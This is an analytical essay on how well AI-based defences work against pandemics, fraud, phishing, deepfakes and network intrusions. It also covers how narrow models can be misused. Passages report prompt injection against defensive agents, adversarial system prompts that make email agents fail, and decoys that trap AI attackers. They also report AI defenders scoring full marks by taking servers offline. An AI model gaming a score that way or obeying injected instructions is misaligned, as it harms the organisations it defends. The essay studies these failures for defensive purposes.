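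Untargeted sequencing has found viruses nobody was looking for. In a study summarized on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, it detected H5N1 bird flu in the spring of 2024 in a set of 78 weekly samples. The study's read counts for SARS-CoV-2 agreed only moderately with a standard laboratory test. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends that laboratories follow any unexpected finding with a second sample and a different kind of test. Confirming a finding this way is sensible before a measure such as closing an airport, but it takes time.

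Better sampling may improve detection more than a better model would. McLaren (2026), in *New preprint*, explains that detection can depend more on how much other microbes obscure the virus than on whom a program samples. Human viruses made up a much larger share of the sequencing reads in wastewater from airplane toilets than in city sewage. SecureBio calls this result preliminary.

### Vaccines, antibodies and antivirals

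Protein models can speed up the design of vaccines and antibodies. They can predict a viral protein's shape from its sequence and propose antibodies that should bind to it or vaccine components that should imitate it, so laboratories have fewer candidates to make and test. But design was a small part of the delay in the last pandemic. Chinese scientists published the SARS-CoV-2 genome around January 11, 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine sequence two days later, so a perfect design model would have saved only about two days. US regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, after another 340 days of trials and preparation for manufacture.

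Scientists designed the vaccine quickly because they had studied related coronaviruses for years. They already knew which protein it should contain and how to keep that protein in the right shape. If an attacker used a virus from a less familiar family, protein models might save months of that groundwork. This is the strongest case for the models, and it suggests using them now, before an outbreak, on virus families that have no vaccine.

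Vaccines designed computationally still have to go through trials and production. Scientists at the University of Washington designed the protein particle in SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine, on a computer, mostly with methods older than today's AI. Because of the time these steps took, South Korea didn't approve the vaccine until June 2022, 18 months after the first mRNA vaccines arrived.

Drugs have similar delays. Pfizer's chemists first made the main ingredient of its antiviral Paxlovid in July 2020, starting from earlier work on SARS, and regulators authorized the drug 17 months later. Antibodies can also stop working as a virus mutates. By early 2023, new coronavirus variants had escaped every antibody that US regulators had authorized to target the virus itself. A model could help redesign an antibody within days, but that helps little if each new version needs many months of testing.

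Two results from 2026 suggest that AI might next help with both biological design and production. Hindustan Times reports that scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, which might lead to new treatments for infections. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. After testing more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, the system had cut the cost of ingredients for a gram of a test protein by about 40%, from $698 to $422. But GPT-5 was a general frontier model, people still had to keep the laboratory running, and making a billion safe doses is much harder than making a test protein cheaply.

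### Which delay matters most

At a four-day doubling time, the possible improvements compare as follows:

| Improvement | Time gained |
|---|---|
| Detect the virus at a tenth of the prevalence | 13 days |
| Report wastewater results after 7 days instead of 19 | 12 days |
| Report them after 3 days instead of 7 | 4 days |
| Design a vaccine instantly instead of in 2 days | 2 days |
| Shorten the next 340 days by a quarter | 85 days |

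Trials and manufacture are the longest delay by far. Suppose a very good network detects a virus when 0.01% of a city has caught it. If nothing slowed the spread, half the city would have caught it 12 doublings later, or in about seven weeks. In reality, the spread would slow as people became immune or stayed home, but a vaccine that took 11 months would still miss the first wave.

Early warning therefore protects people mainly if they can do something useful that same week. An extra 13 days is very valuable to a city that has masks in storage and a plan for isolating cases, but much less valuable to one that can only wait at least ten months for a vaccine. In the article by 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccine research, hospital preparedness and other defenses that would also help in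 natural pandemics.

### Measures that work without identifying the pathogen

The claim that biology favors attackers relies on comparing the design of a weapon with the slow delivery of a vaccine. Defenses that work against unidentified pathogens, such as filters, avoid that delay. An attacker also can't get around a filter by changing the virus's proteins.

Three such measures work against pathogens that spread through the air. Filters remove particles from indoor air. Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light, typically at 222 nanometers, that damages viruses. This light penetrates human skin much less than ordinary germicidal light, so people can stay in the room. Respirators protect the wearer, and governments can stockpile them for the workers who keep hospitals, power plants and food supplies running.

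The effect of cleaner air is fairly easy to estimate. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus settles at

*E* / (*λV*),

where *E* is the rate at which infected people release it, *V* is the room's volume and *λ* is the number of times per hour that ventilation, filters and lamps clean the equivalent of all the air in the room. If ventilation provides two air changes an hour and filters add six, *λ* rises from 2 to 8 and the concentration falls to a quarter. At low doses, the risk of infection falls by about as much. This matches the factor of 4 that Buterin assumed for clean air.

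His estimate applies to a whole society, however, and people also infect each other at home, outdoors and at close range. If a share *c* of infections happens in rooms with clean air, total transmission falls to 1 − 0.75*c* of its former level. Suppose each infected person infects 2.4 others, about five days later, which gives a doubling time of four days:

| Share of infections in rooms with clean air | People infected by each case | Result |
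|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | Cases double every 4 days |
| 50% | 1.5 | Cases double about every 8.5 days |
| 78% | 1.0 | Cases stay level |
| 90% | 0.8 | The outbreak shrinks |

Clean air in half of the relevant places would slow this outbreak but not stop it. The virus would take about 57 days instead of 27 to spread from 0.01% to 1% of the population. That gain of 30 days is more than twice what a tenfold improvement in detection provides, and it adds to any time gained from earlier warning. Isolation and respirators might then bring transmission below the level at which the outbreak grows.

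The calculation makes these measures look simpler than they are. Few trials have measured how many infections filters or far-UVC lamps prevent in ordinary buildings. Far-UVC also produces some ozone, so rooms that use it still need ventilation. Someone has to install and maintain the equipment in schools, offices and buses before an attack, when the benefit seems remote. The equipment would not stop a pathogen that spread mainly through food, insects or touch.

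Even so, these measures weaken the argument that attackers must win in biology, at least against a society that has cleaned its air and stored enough respirators. Few societies have done so, as Barnett and Scher could reply, but that is a problem of spending and planning that narrow models can do little to solve.

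## How reliable detectors of fraud, fake media and intrusions are

Detectors of fraud, fake media and intrusions learn from past attacks, so they can become less reliable when attackers change their methods. An air filter doesn't have this problem, because it removes a redesigned virus as well as an old one. Banks have still used detectors to catch fraud for decades, but many detectors of fake video and audio do little better than guessing on recent material. This difference depends more on what data defenders have and how easily attackers can test their attacks in advance than on model size, which explains little of it.

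### Payment fraud

Banks usually combine two kinds of score. A known-pattern score comes from a classifier trained on past payments, which might learn that thieves often test a stolen card with a $1 purchase before they buy electronics. An anomaly score measures how far a payment departs from the customer's habits. If someone usually spends about $40, with a standard deviation of $20, a $200 payment is eight standard deviations above normal. Anomaly scores can reveal a new kind of fraud, but they also flag honest customers who make an unusually large purchase, such as a sofa.

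The bank then has to decide when to act. Suppose a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent, an undetected fraud costs *L*, and interrupting an honest customer costs *c*. If interrupting always stops the fraud, it is worthwhile when

*p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*).

A bank can act on much weaker suspicions of fraud if it has a cheap second check. For a $500 payment, freezing the account at a cost of $50 makes sense only if the probability of fraud is above about 9%, while sending a text message that costs 50 cents makes sense above 0.1%.

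The best-known official figures come from the US Treasury, which makes about 1.4 billion payments a year worth $6.9 trillion, according to Gizmodo. It began using AI against check fraud in fiscal year 2023 and recovered over $375 million that year, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI*. The next year it recovered $1 billion, as Egan, in *AI helped the feds catch $1 billion of fraud in one year*, reports. The Treasury also announced a larger total of more than $4 billion for 2024, up from $652.7 million. CDO Magazine breaks it down:

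| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Identifying and prioritizing high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion prevented |
| Finding check fraud faster with machine learning | $1 billion recovered |
| Wider risk-based screening | $500 million prevented |
| Changes to the payment schedule | $180 million prevented |

Only the check-fraud figure is explicitly attributed to machine learning. Machine learning's true share of the total could be higher, since Gizmodo reports that the Treasury also used it to prioritize high-risk transactions. Government Executive (2024) attributes the total only "in part" to such tools.

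These are large sums, but they don't show how good the detector is:

- Recovered money had already gone out. The Treasury may get it back from a bank that cashed a stolen check, which leaves the bank with the loss.
- Nobody knows how much fraud the Treasury missed, so the figures don't give a detection rate. Check fraud rose 385% nationwide after the pandemic began, and recoveries could have grown even if the model caught the same share as before.
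- The figures don't include the number of honest payments that the Treasury delayed, or what its older methods would have recovered.

Fraud models degrade as criminals change their methods, so banks keep retraining them. Customers help by reporting payments they didn't make, but these reports can arrive weeks late. Banks often can't tell whether a payment they blocked was fraudulent.

Scams that persuade the victim to pay are harder to catch. The payment comes from the customer's own phone, with the right password, and the customer will confirm it by text message. The bank has to look for other evidence, such as a newly opened account receiving money from many strangers.

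### Phishing

Email filters examine the sender, links, attachments and wording, and AI mainly helps attackers with the wording. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that AI-written phishing resembles legitimate email more closely than older phishing. Earlier research cited in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that traditional detectors, including Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint, became substantially less accurate when a language model rephrased phishing messages.

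Many tests of newer filters are too small to show much about how reliable the filters are. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) generated about 300 phishing emails and kept only the 88 that were realistic enough. Even a filter that caught all 88 could plausibly miss about 3% of other such emails.

Language models can also filter phishing messages, but on their own they tend to flag too many legitimate ones. In *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026) gave their models some of the user's past legitimate email and data on the reputation of links and domains. This cut false positives by two-thirds for one open model, Llama4-Scout, which reached an F1 score of 0.97. If half the test messages were phishing, and precision and the detection rate were both 97%, the filter would wrongly flag 3% of legitimate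 messages. For someone who receives 100 legitimate emails a day, the extra information would reduce the number sent to the spam folder from nine to three, which is still too many for most people.

The extra information helps because most attackers don't have it, but an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account does, and also writes from an address with a good reputation. A model's instructions matter too. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports failure rates above 97% for AI email agents given instructions that the researchers chose to make them fail, compared with roughly 9% to 20% for people in phishing simulations. This is a worst case, but it shows that a capable model can be a poor filter if it is badly configured.

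Attackers can also test their messages by opening an account with their target's email provider and sending themselves new versions until one gets through. Chen, Wu and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of AI-written phishing and found that 15 of the 18 defenses they examined work only after the message is written, when the attacker can still change it. The other three screen requests to the language model, and attackers can avoid them by running an open-weight model.

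Each message that gets through may also do more harm. Chen and colleagues cite industry click rates of up to 54% for AI-assisted campaigns, compared with about 12% for traditional ones. Some protection should therefore work after the click. A passkey, for example, won't log the user in to a fake website, however convincing the email was.

### Fake media

Detectors of fake media look for traces that AI generators leave behind, such as lips that don't match the speech. Researchers often measure these detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

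Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on media that people had actually shared and suspected of being fake in 2024. The collection includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Open-source detectors that had done very well on their original tests did badly on it. The researchers then trained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest:

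| Detector | Medium | Original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Before the further training, average AUC was 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the original tests. Chandra and colleagues report a 50% drop for video, but the individual scores they list imply a drop of about 41%.

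The collection is probably harder to classify than ordinary social media content, because people often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves. But people most need a detector for such items.

The best commercial detectors were right about 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. The audio figure may be too high, because when the team had no reliable source for a clip, it labeled the clip fake only if there were audible signs and at least two commercial detectors agreed. The best image detector missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of its alarms were correct. A newsroom could reasonably treat an alarm as a reason to investigate a picture, but not treat the absence of one as proof that the picture is real.

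Recent training data seem to matter more than a large or proprietary model. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81% accuracy by tuning a simple open-source approach more carefully, almost matching the best commercial image detector. But in both studies the training and test items came from the same collection, so the results show that retraining can help, but not how long the benefit lasts when new generators appear.

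Even after retraining, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which anyone can add, and video detectors were about 35% less accurate when the fake part was something other than a face, such as an object.

Research from 2026 also describes detectors doing worse on real-world material than in the laboratory. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector with an AUC of about 99% on controlled collections and about 80% on WildDeepfake, a collection of videos from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a set of deceptive images on which leading detectors perform close to chance, and a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeat most open-source detectors. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which small, deliberate alterations defeat detectors that otherwise perform well. Deepfake-Eval-2024 also predates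 the generators of 2026, so even a detector that does well on it might fail now.

#### Watermarks and signed provenance

Detectors have to guess where a file came from. Two other methods add evidence of its origin when someone creates it.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI generator adds to its output, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels. Software built to detect the pattern can find it with few false alarms, often even in a compressed image. But this works only if the generator's developer cooperates. People who run an open-weight model can usually switch the watermark off, and heavy editing can destroy it.

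Signed provenance is mainly useful for verifying honest media. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made the file, then signs the record and the file's contents with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the file. C2PA is the main industry standard for such records. A valid signature shows which device or organization signed the file, but not that the scene was genuine, since someone can photograph a fake image on a screen.

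| Method | Works on | A positive result means | A negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Any file | The file is probably fake | Little, if the generator is new |
| Watermark | Output of cooperating generators | AI almost certainly made or altered it | Little |
| Signed provenance | Files from participating devices and programs | The signer vouches for this version | Little, while most honest files are unsigned |

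Signed provenance records don't become less reliable as generators improve, because making a better fake doesn't help anyone forge a signature. But they depend on adoption. A screenshot removes the record, and some websites delete it when users upload a file. The records are most useful where one organization can require them, as when an insurer accepts only signed photographs from its own app. When an unexpected video call appears to come from the finance director, it is simpler to hang up and call back on a known number.

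### AI agents that defend networks

Intrusion detectors use the same two methods as banks. They look for known malicious files or commands, and for unusual behavior, such as an accountant's computer scanning the network at night. Unusual behavior is common in offices, where people travel and install new programs. It should stand out more in a factory or power plant, where machines exchange similar messages all day. But plant operators have few recorded attacks to learn from, and an automatic response might stop equipment that has to keep running.

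Some developers now let AI agents respond to intrusions as well as report them. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that products covered by the EU Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, need AI defenders that run continuously. He claims that alias2-mini, a model organizations can run on their own machines, matched a frontier model's defensive results and detected an attacker ten times faster. He works for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini. The model has about 30 billion parameters, according to *Synthetic APTs* (2026), another paper on the company's technology.

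The original experiments are less favorable to the small model. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, had Claude Opus 4.6 attack four simulated networks. Either alias2-mini or a second Claude Opus 4.6 defended them, with administrator access that the attacker lacked. On the networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker had an hour to collect "flags", pieces of data planted on the machines. The table gives the results for defenders that could act on every machine:

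| Network | No defender | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags lost | None lost | None lost |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines lost in about 4 hours | 6 lost in about 12 hours | 11 lost in under 5 hours |
| Health care provider and government agency | All machines lost after about 48 hours | None lost in about 7 hours | None lost in under 5 hours |

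The small model's perfect scores in the first two rows overstate how well it defended. On the 30-machine network, both defenders won by setting firewalls that made every server unreachable, which would have caused an outage at a real company. Scores depended only on lost flags, so this earned full marks.

*Certifying Ghosts* cites results from 23 contests between AI attackers and defenders, in which the defenders patched 54% of the flaws and the attackers got in 28% of the time. When the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, their advantage was no longer statistically significant.

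On the technology company's network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 after about two hours, which makes alias2-mini about six times faster, not ten. But alias2-mini didn't change the company's passwords, left the default passwords on the monitoring tools, and locked itself out after four hours. The attacker took over as many machines as it had with no defender. *Certifying Ghosts* cites the fast detection but not this result.

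Claude Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker considerably but also lost. It changed the staff passwords but not the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools, which had recorded Claude's commands, and read a new administrator password.

In the last exercise, alias2-mini contributed little to the successful defense. It put firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, while strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out. The attacker had compromised only three machines in an undefended session of about four hours, so it might not have got far in that time anyway.

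Each defender had only one run on each of the last two networks in the table. The researchers had also written the defender's instructions for Claude, which put the small model at a disadvantage. In *Synthetic APTs*, the attacker won all five listed contests against alias2-mini in one scenario and none of the five in another. The network's existing security seems to have mattered more than which model defended it.

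Alias Robotics has also tested an AI defender on robots, which resemble industrial equipment more than an office network does. The attacker's success rate fell from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. The company ran these tests itself, and its product combines the AI agent with a firewall and other protections, so the results don't show how much the agent contributed.

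### Decoys

A decoy is a fake password, file or server that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Any contact with it is suspicious, so a decoy can produce very few false alarms even without a sophisticated model.

AI attackers seem easy to catch with traps. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), from the security company Horizon3.ai, describes a test in which 21 AI models took the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human security testers. When models identified something as a trap in their reasoning, they still attacked it 73% of the time.

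But the models answered 174 written queries rather than breaking into real networks. Each query showed what an intruder might see, such as a list of files, and the models marked what they would attack. Marking a suspected trap carried no penalty, whereas a real intruder could lose access. The human figure comes from an earlier study with 47 participants.

The company concludes that greater capability doesn't make models resist traps, but its results give some reason to doubt this. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for them 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%. GPT-5.4 did so 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 72%. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that decoys' effectiveness depends sharply on whether the attacker's instructions mention deception, and attackers can easily add such instructions. Horizon3's chief executive also acknowledges that a capable attacker may recognize a decoy, according to The Straits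 Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*.

Researchers disagree about whether decoys do more than raise an alarm. Horizon3 found no sign that decoys drew AI models away from real targets, and the models were better than humans at finding real weaknesses. Tracebit (2026), which sells decoys, claims that they can divert AI agents and waste their time, based on about ten runs per model and scenario in one cloud environment. The contractor Booz Allen says that its best setup cut attackers' success by more than 95% within a two-hour limit, but that setup also included automatic responses. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, an academic paper by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, also suggests a larger role for decoys. It describes ones that exploit specific weaknesses of language models, for instance by trapping an agent in a loop.

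Decoys may be most useful inside the network. The Straits Times reports that all ten frontier models tested by another security company, Ensign, broke into its test system, but at least half struggled to steal login details and move between machines consistently. GPT-6 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range suggests this weakness may not last.

### What makes a detector last

Four conditions explain much of the difference between these cases:

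| | Recent labeled examples | Control of the channel | Cheap second check | Can attackers test in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Many, from customers | The bank can hold a payment | Text message | Only by risking a stolen card |
| Phishing | Many, from users | Email providers can hold a message | Calling the sender | Yes, with their own accounts |
| Fake media | Few, and slow to label | Weak, since copies spread everywhere | Sometimes, by finding the original | Yes, if the detector is public |
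| Intrusions | Few | The company runs the network | Rarely, since it takes an expert | Partly, by buying the same product |
| Decoys | Not needed | The company chooses where they go | Often unnecessary | Hard, if each network's decoys differ |

The cost of each attempt to the attacker can matter more than the detection rate. If a detector misses a share *m* of attempts, each attempt costs *k*, and attempts are independent, the attacker pays *k*/*m* on average for each success. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attempts. If each attempt uses up a stolen card bought for $10, a success costs $1,000 on average, which may be more than the thief can steal with it. If a forger can test each version of a video on a downloaded copy of the detector for one cent, a successful video costs $1 on average, and the forger can then post it everywhere. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% would raise the cost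 of that video to $10.

Giving everyone defensive AI that runs on their own devices would give it to attackers too. For example, a phone app that detects fake videos protects the user's privacy but gives forgers a copy to practice on. Chandra and colleagues share their collection only with verified researchers for a similar reason. Developers could keep the strongest detector on a server and limit how often anyone can query it, but users would then have to trust the server's owner.

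Small models are often good enough for this work if they are regularly retrained on recent examples. That is hard for a small bank or a town council, which sees few attacks of its own and may never update a detector after installing it. A shared service that collects examples from many organizations and retrains the model for all of them would probably help such organizations more than a larger model would.

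## How far narrow models can themselves be misused or fail

A shared service that retrains one fraud detector for hundreds of small banks would also give all of them the same blind spots. A protective model can therefore do harm even if no criminal ever gets hold of it. The claim that narrow models carry little risk has to hold against three dangers:

- Harmful output: the model's ordinary answers help an attacker, as when a flaw finder points to a flaw that nobody has repaired.
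- Retraining: someone alters the model until it does something harmful.
- Failure: defenders rely on the model, and it misses an attack or stops working.

### Four models compared

Corsi and colleagues list six factors that influence whether an AI system mostly threatens society or mostly protects it:

1. Raw capability is what the model can do, in breadth and depth, before anyone adds safeguards.
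2. Access and control cover who can use the model as it stands, at what cost, and how much they can do with it.
3. Adaptability is how easily people can retrain the model or transfer what it has learned to another one.
4. Release and spread cover how the developer distributes the model and how easily it runs on ordinary devices.
5. Safeguards include filters, refusals and monitoring of how people use the model.
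6. Social context means regulation and relations between countries.

Corsi and colleagues give no way to measure these factors, and they work through only one example, disinformation. Applying the factors to four defensive models is therefore a matter of judgment:

| | Fraud classifier | DNA-order screener | Small open-weight flaw finder | Protein design model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | One shallow skill | One skill, deeper if it predicts function | Moderate depth in code | Great depth in one field |
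| Access | The bank's staff | DNA suppliers | Anyone | Ranges from a few researchers to anyone |
| Adaptability | Low | Low to moderate | High | High if the parameters are public |
| Release | Stays in the bank | Sold or lent to suppliers | Nobody can recall it | Often the same |
| Safeguards | Ordinary bank security | Logs and customer checks | Few that last | Rare |
| Social context | Strict bank regulation | Rules cover some suppliers | Few rules on release | Few rules on release |

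The fraud classifier looks safe on nearly every row. It classifies one bank's payments, and someone who stole and retrained it would only get a model that recognizes some other pattern in payment data.

A DNA-order screener that compares orders with a list is almost as safe. Its main weakness is that matches can be ambiguous, because pathogens share long stretches of sequence with relatives that pose little risk to people. *Securemaxx*, a post about a screening tool for AI agents, describes one remedy, which is to search a curated database of regulated pathogens and toxins so that every match deserves attention. A screener that predicts a protein's function needs deeper biological knowledge, which could be more useful to an attacker.

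The flaw finder's ordinary output can already help attackers as well as defenders. Corsi and colleagues think tight control of access can limit misuse of even a very capable model. A developer who publishes the model's parameters gives up that control.

The protein design model is narrower than the flaw finder. It can't write code, hold a conversation or pursue a goal, but it might supply the one step that a trained biologist lacks. A model's danger therefore depends less on how narrow it is than on whether its skill is scarce and useful to an attacker. A model built for protection can still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

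Retraining can also cause harm by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by training it further on harmless material, and standard tests often failed to detect this. The paper is about advanced general models, but a hospital that retrains a small security model on its own records could have the same problem.

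### What is known about biological design models

The most systematic assessment is the *Global Risk Index*, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. The index found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, in eight categories such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and then assessed the misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability of 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026).

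RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of 57 tools a red rating, which indicates high concern, and 15 an amber rating, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Bengio and colleagues report that 61.5% of the red-rated tools (eight of 13) were fully open source.

The team deliberately chose advanced tools, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. Half of the chosen tools raised no immediate concern. Availability also counts toward the rating, so open tools were more likely to be rated red. The index was meant to identify tools for closer testing, which Zakaria calls urgent, and a red rating falls well short of proof that someone could build a weapon with the tool.

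Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers more models in less depth. It counted 1,196 models released since September 2024, including frontier language models, and looked for any documented safeguard:

| | Share with a safeguard |
|---|---|
| All models | 3.2% |
| Frontier language models | 95% |
| All other models | 1.4% |

The last row represents about 17 models. Only 2.5% of all models had a documented risk assessment, and most of those were frontier language models. An earlier survey of 375 biological models, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found safeguards in 3%, so the newer count shows little sign of improvement.

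The true share of models with safeguards may be somewhat higher. Epoch AI checked every reported safeguard by hand, but it used a language model to read most of the papers, and that model may have missed some. Many of the models surveyed do something harmless, so a missing safeguard isn't evidence of danger. Even models with safeguards may not be safe, since some protections, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, have proved only partly durable.

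Limits on computing power would do little to restrict these models. Epoch AI reports that the largest training runs for biology-specific models used about a hundredth of the computing power of those for frontier models, and that a lack of good data seems to hold the field back more than a lack of chips. A cap like the one Aguirre proposes could prevent superintelligence without affecting any red-rated tool. Universities make most of the published models, so any new rule would mainly affect academic groups with small budgets and little experience of security reviews.

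### Harm with little computing power

Puri measured how quickly small language models are improving. He collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. The best of these models scored 52%.

He then estimated how much computing power past attacks would have needed if AI had produced the material. His cases included a campaign of automated political posts around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. For each case, he counted the texts, images and audio clips an attacker would have to generate, and measured the computing power needed to produce each kind. Consumer hardware could generate the material for nearly all the campaigns. Ten older data-center chips, available secondhand for thousands of dollars in total, would be enough even for his upper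 estimates.

Puri measured the cost of producing the material and didn't test whether it would fool anyone. He assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, which he admits nobody has fully proved. Some studies he cites support the assumption. In one, people recognized fake faces from a small image model only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of his simulations involved biology.

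Most of his evidence is about small models, which need not be narrow. A language model with 7 billion parameters can write a scam email, a poem or a recipe. But he also mentions DeepNude, an app based on a lightweight image model that only turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Copies of it still contribute to sexual extortion. The model was narrow and had no scientific depth, but it has harmed many people.

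### How much a narrow model adds to what attackers have

Developers who want to release a narrow model can argue that it should be judged by its marginal risk. An attacker who already has a capable general model gains little from a weaker specialized one.

In flaw finding, an attacker gains only the flaws that the new model finds and their existing tools miss. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the frontier model found every flaw that the small model did, so an attacker who already had the frontier model would gain nothing from the small one. Much flaw finding today seems to be roughly like this, since attackers can already run capable open-weight models offline, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

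The argument needs three qualifications:

- Models don't always find the same flaws, as Google's test on Chrome showed, so a weaker model may still add something.
- Price matters as well as skill. A cheap model such as Cisco's Antares could let an attacker search many more programs, even if it misses most of the flaws in each.
- The baseline moves. If each of ten releases raises attackers' success rate by 5% over the previous level, every one of them looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%.

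The argument also limits the benefits a developer can claim. If attackers gain nothing from a small flaw finder because they can download a better model, defenders can download that model too. The small model's value then has to come from its price, privacy or ease of use. These can be good reasons to use it, especially for a company that searches its own code, which an attacker may not have.

#### Where specialized models add more

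In specialist biology, general models haven't made specialized ones redundant. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a study in which specialized models predicted gene activity better than general DNA models, although further training might close the gap. The study compared only biological models, not chatbots, but it still suggests that an attacker with a general model could gain something from a specialized one.

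General models contribute other skills. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that frontier models matched or beat PhD biologists at tasks based on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity. General agents can also help people use specialized tools, many of which are hard to operate without training in both biology and computing.

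Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that this combination creates risks that neither kind of model poses to the same degree alone. A simple example shows how. Suppose a project has two hard steps, and someone without AI has a 10% chance of completing each. A specialized model raises the chance for one step to 50%, and a general agent does the same for the other:

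| Help available | Chance of completing both steps |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Specialized model only | 5% |
| General agent only | 5% |
| Both | 25% |

A test of either model alone would show a gain of four percentage points, but the two together add 24. If capable general agents are already available, a new design model should be judged by how much it adds to them, which is 20 points in this example.

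The Forum represents companies that make frontier models, and the numbers in the example are invented. Researchers have only begun to measure the real effect. RAND tested whether seven frontier agents could choose suitable biological tools, and studied how the agents handled two of those tools. According to the Forum, such tests show that agents can already do the early parts of this work.

The need for laboratory work limits how much either kind of model can help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-designed proteins often don't work as intended, so someone has to make and test them. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, argues that agents still struggle with hands-on laboratory skills and unexpected physical results. It therefore predicts that AI will help some attackers much more than others, and identifies well-funded groups with suitable facilities as the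 greatest concern. At present, a protein design model probably helps a novice only a little and a trained team more. Legal limits make this hard to test directly, so both estimates are uncertain.

### When defenders rely on a model that fails

Attackers can sometimes take control of a defensive model as well as evade it. An AI agent that reads websites, emails or code may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there. Bengio and colleagues warn that an organization whose AI defenses have been compromised in a way like this could become vulnerable to other attacks. Narrowness helps prevent such takeovers. A fraud classifier takes in numbers and returns a number, so an attacker can mislead it about a payment but can't tell it to do something else. A security language model that reads an attacker's files doesn't have this protection.

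#### Staff who stop checking

People tend to trust a system that sounds confident and is usually right. The cost of this may be hard to see until attackers change their methods. Suppose a model catches 90% of attacks, and staff who check independently catch 80%:

| | Staff keep checking | Staff rely on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model catches 90% | 98% caught | 90% caught |
| Model's rate falls to 40% | 88% caught | 40% caught |

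In ordinary times, reassigning its staff lowers the organization's detection rate by only eight percentage points and saves a lot of money. After the model's detection rate falls, the organization catches half as many attacks as its staff would have caught without the model. It may also take longer to notice the problem, because the staff who might have seen what the model missed have been reassigned.

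People can't realistically check everything, since the model is meant to save them time. A bank could instead have staff examine a small random sample of the payments the model approved. If the model normally misses one fraud in 10,000 payments, the sample would have to be large to show a change in that rate, so the bank should also include test cases with known answers.

#### Many institutions with one blind spot

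Suppose 1,000 banks have detectors that each miss 1% of new fraud methods, and a gang tries 100 methods. If the detectors make independent mistakes, each method works at about ten banks. If all the banks use the same detector, most methods fail everywhere, but there is a 63% chance that at least one works at all 1,000. The average number of vulnerable banks per method is the same in both cases, but a gang that finds a method that works everywhere can use it thousands of times before anyone retrains the detector.

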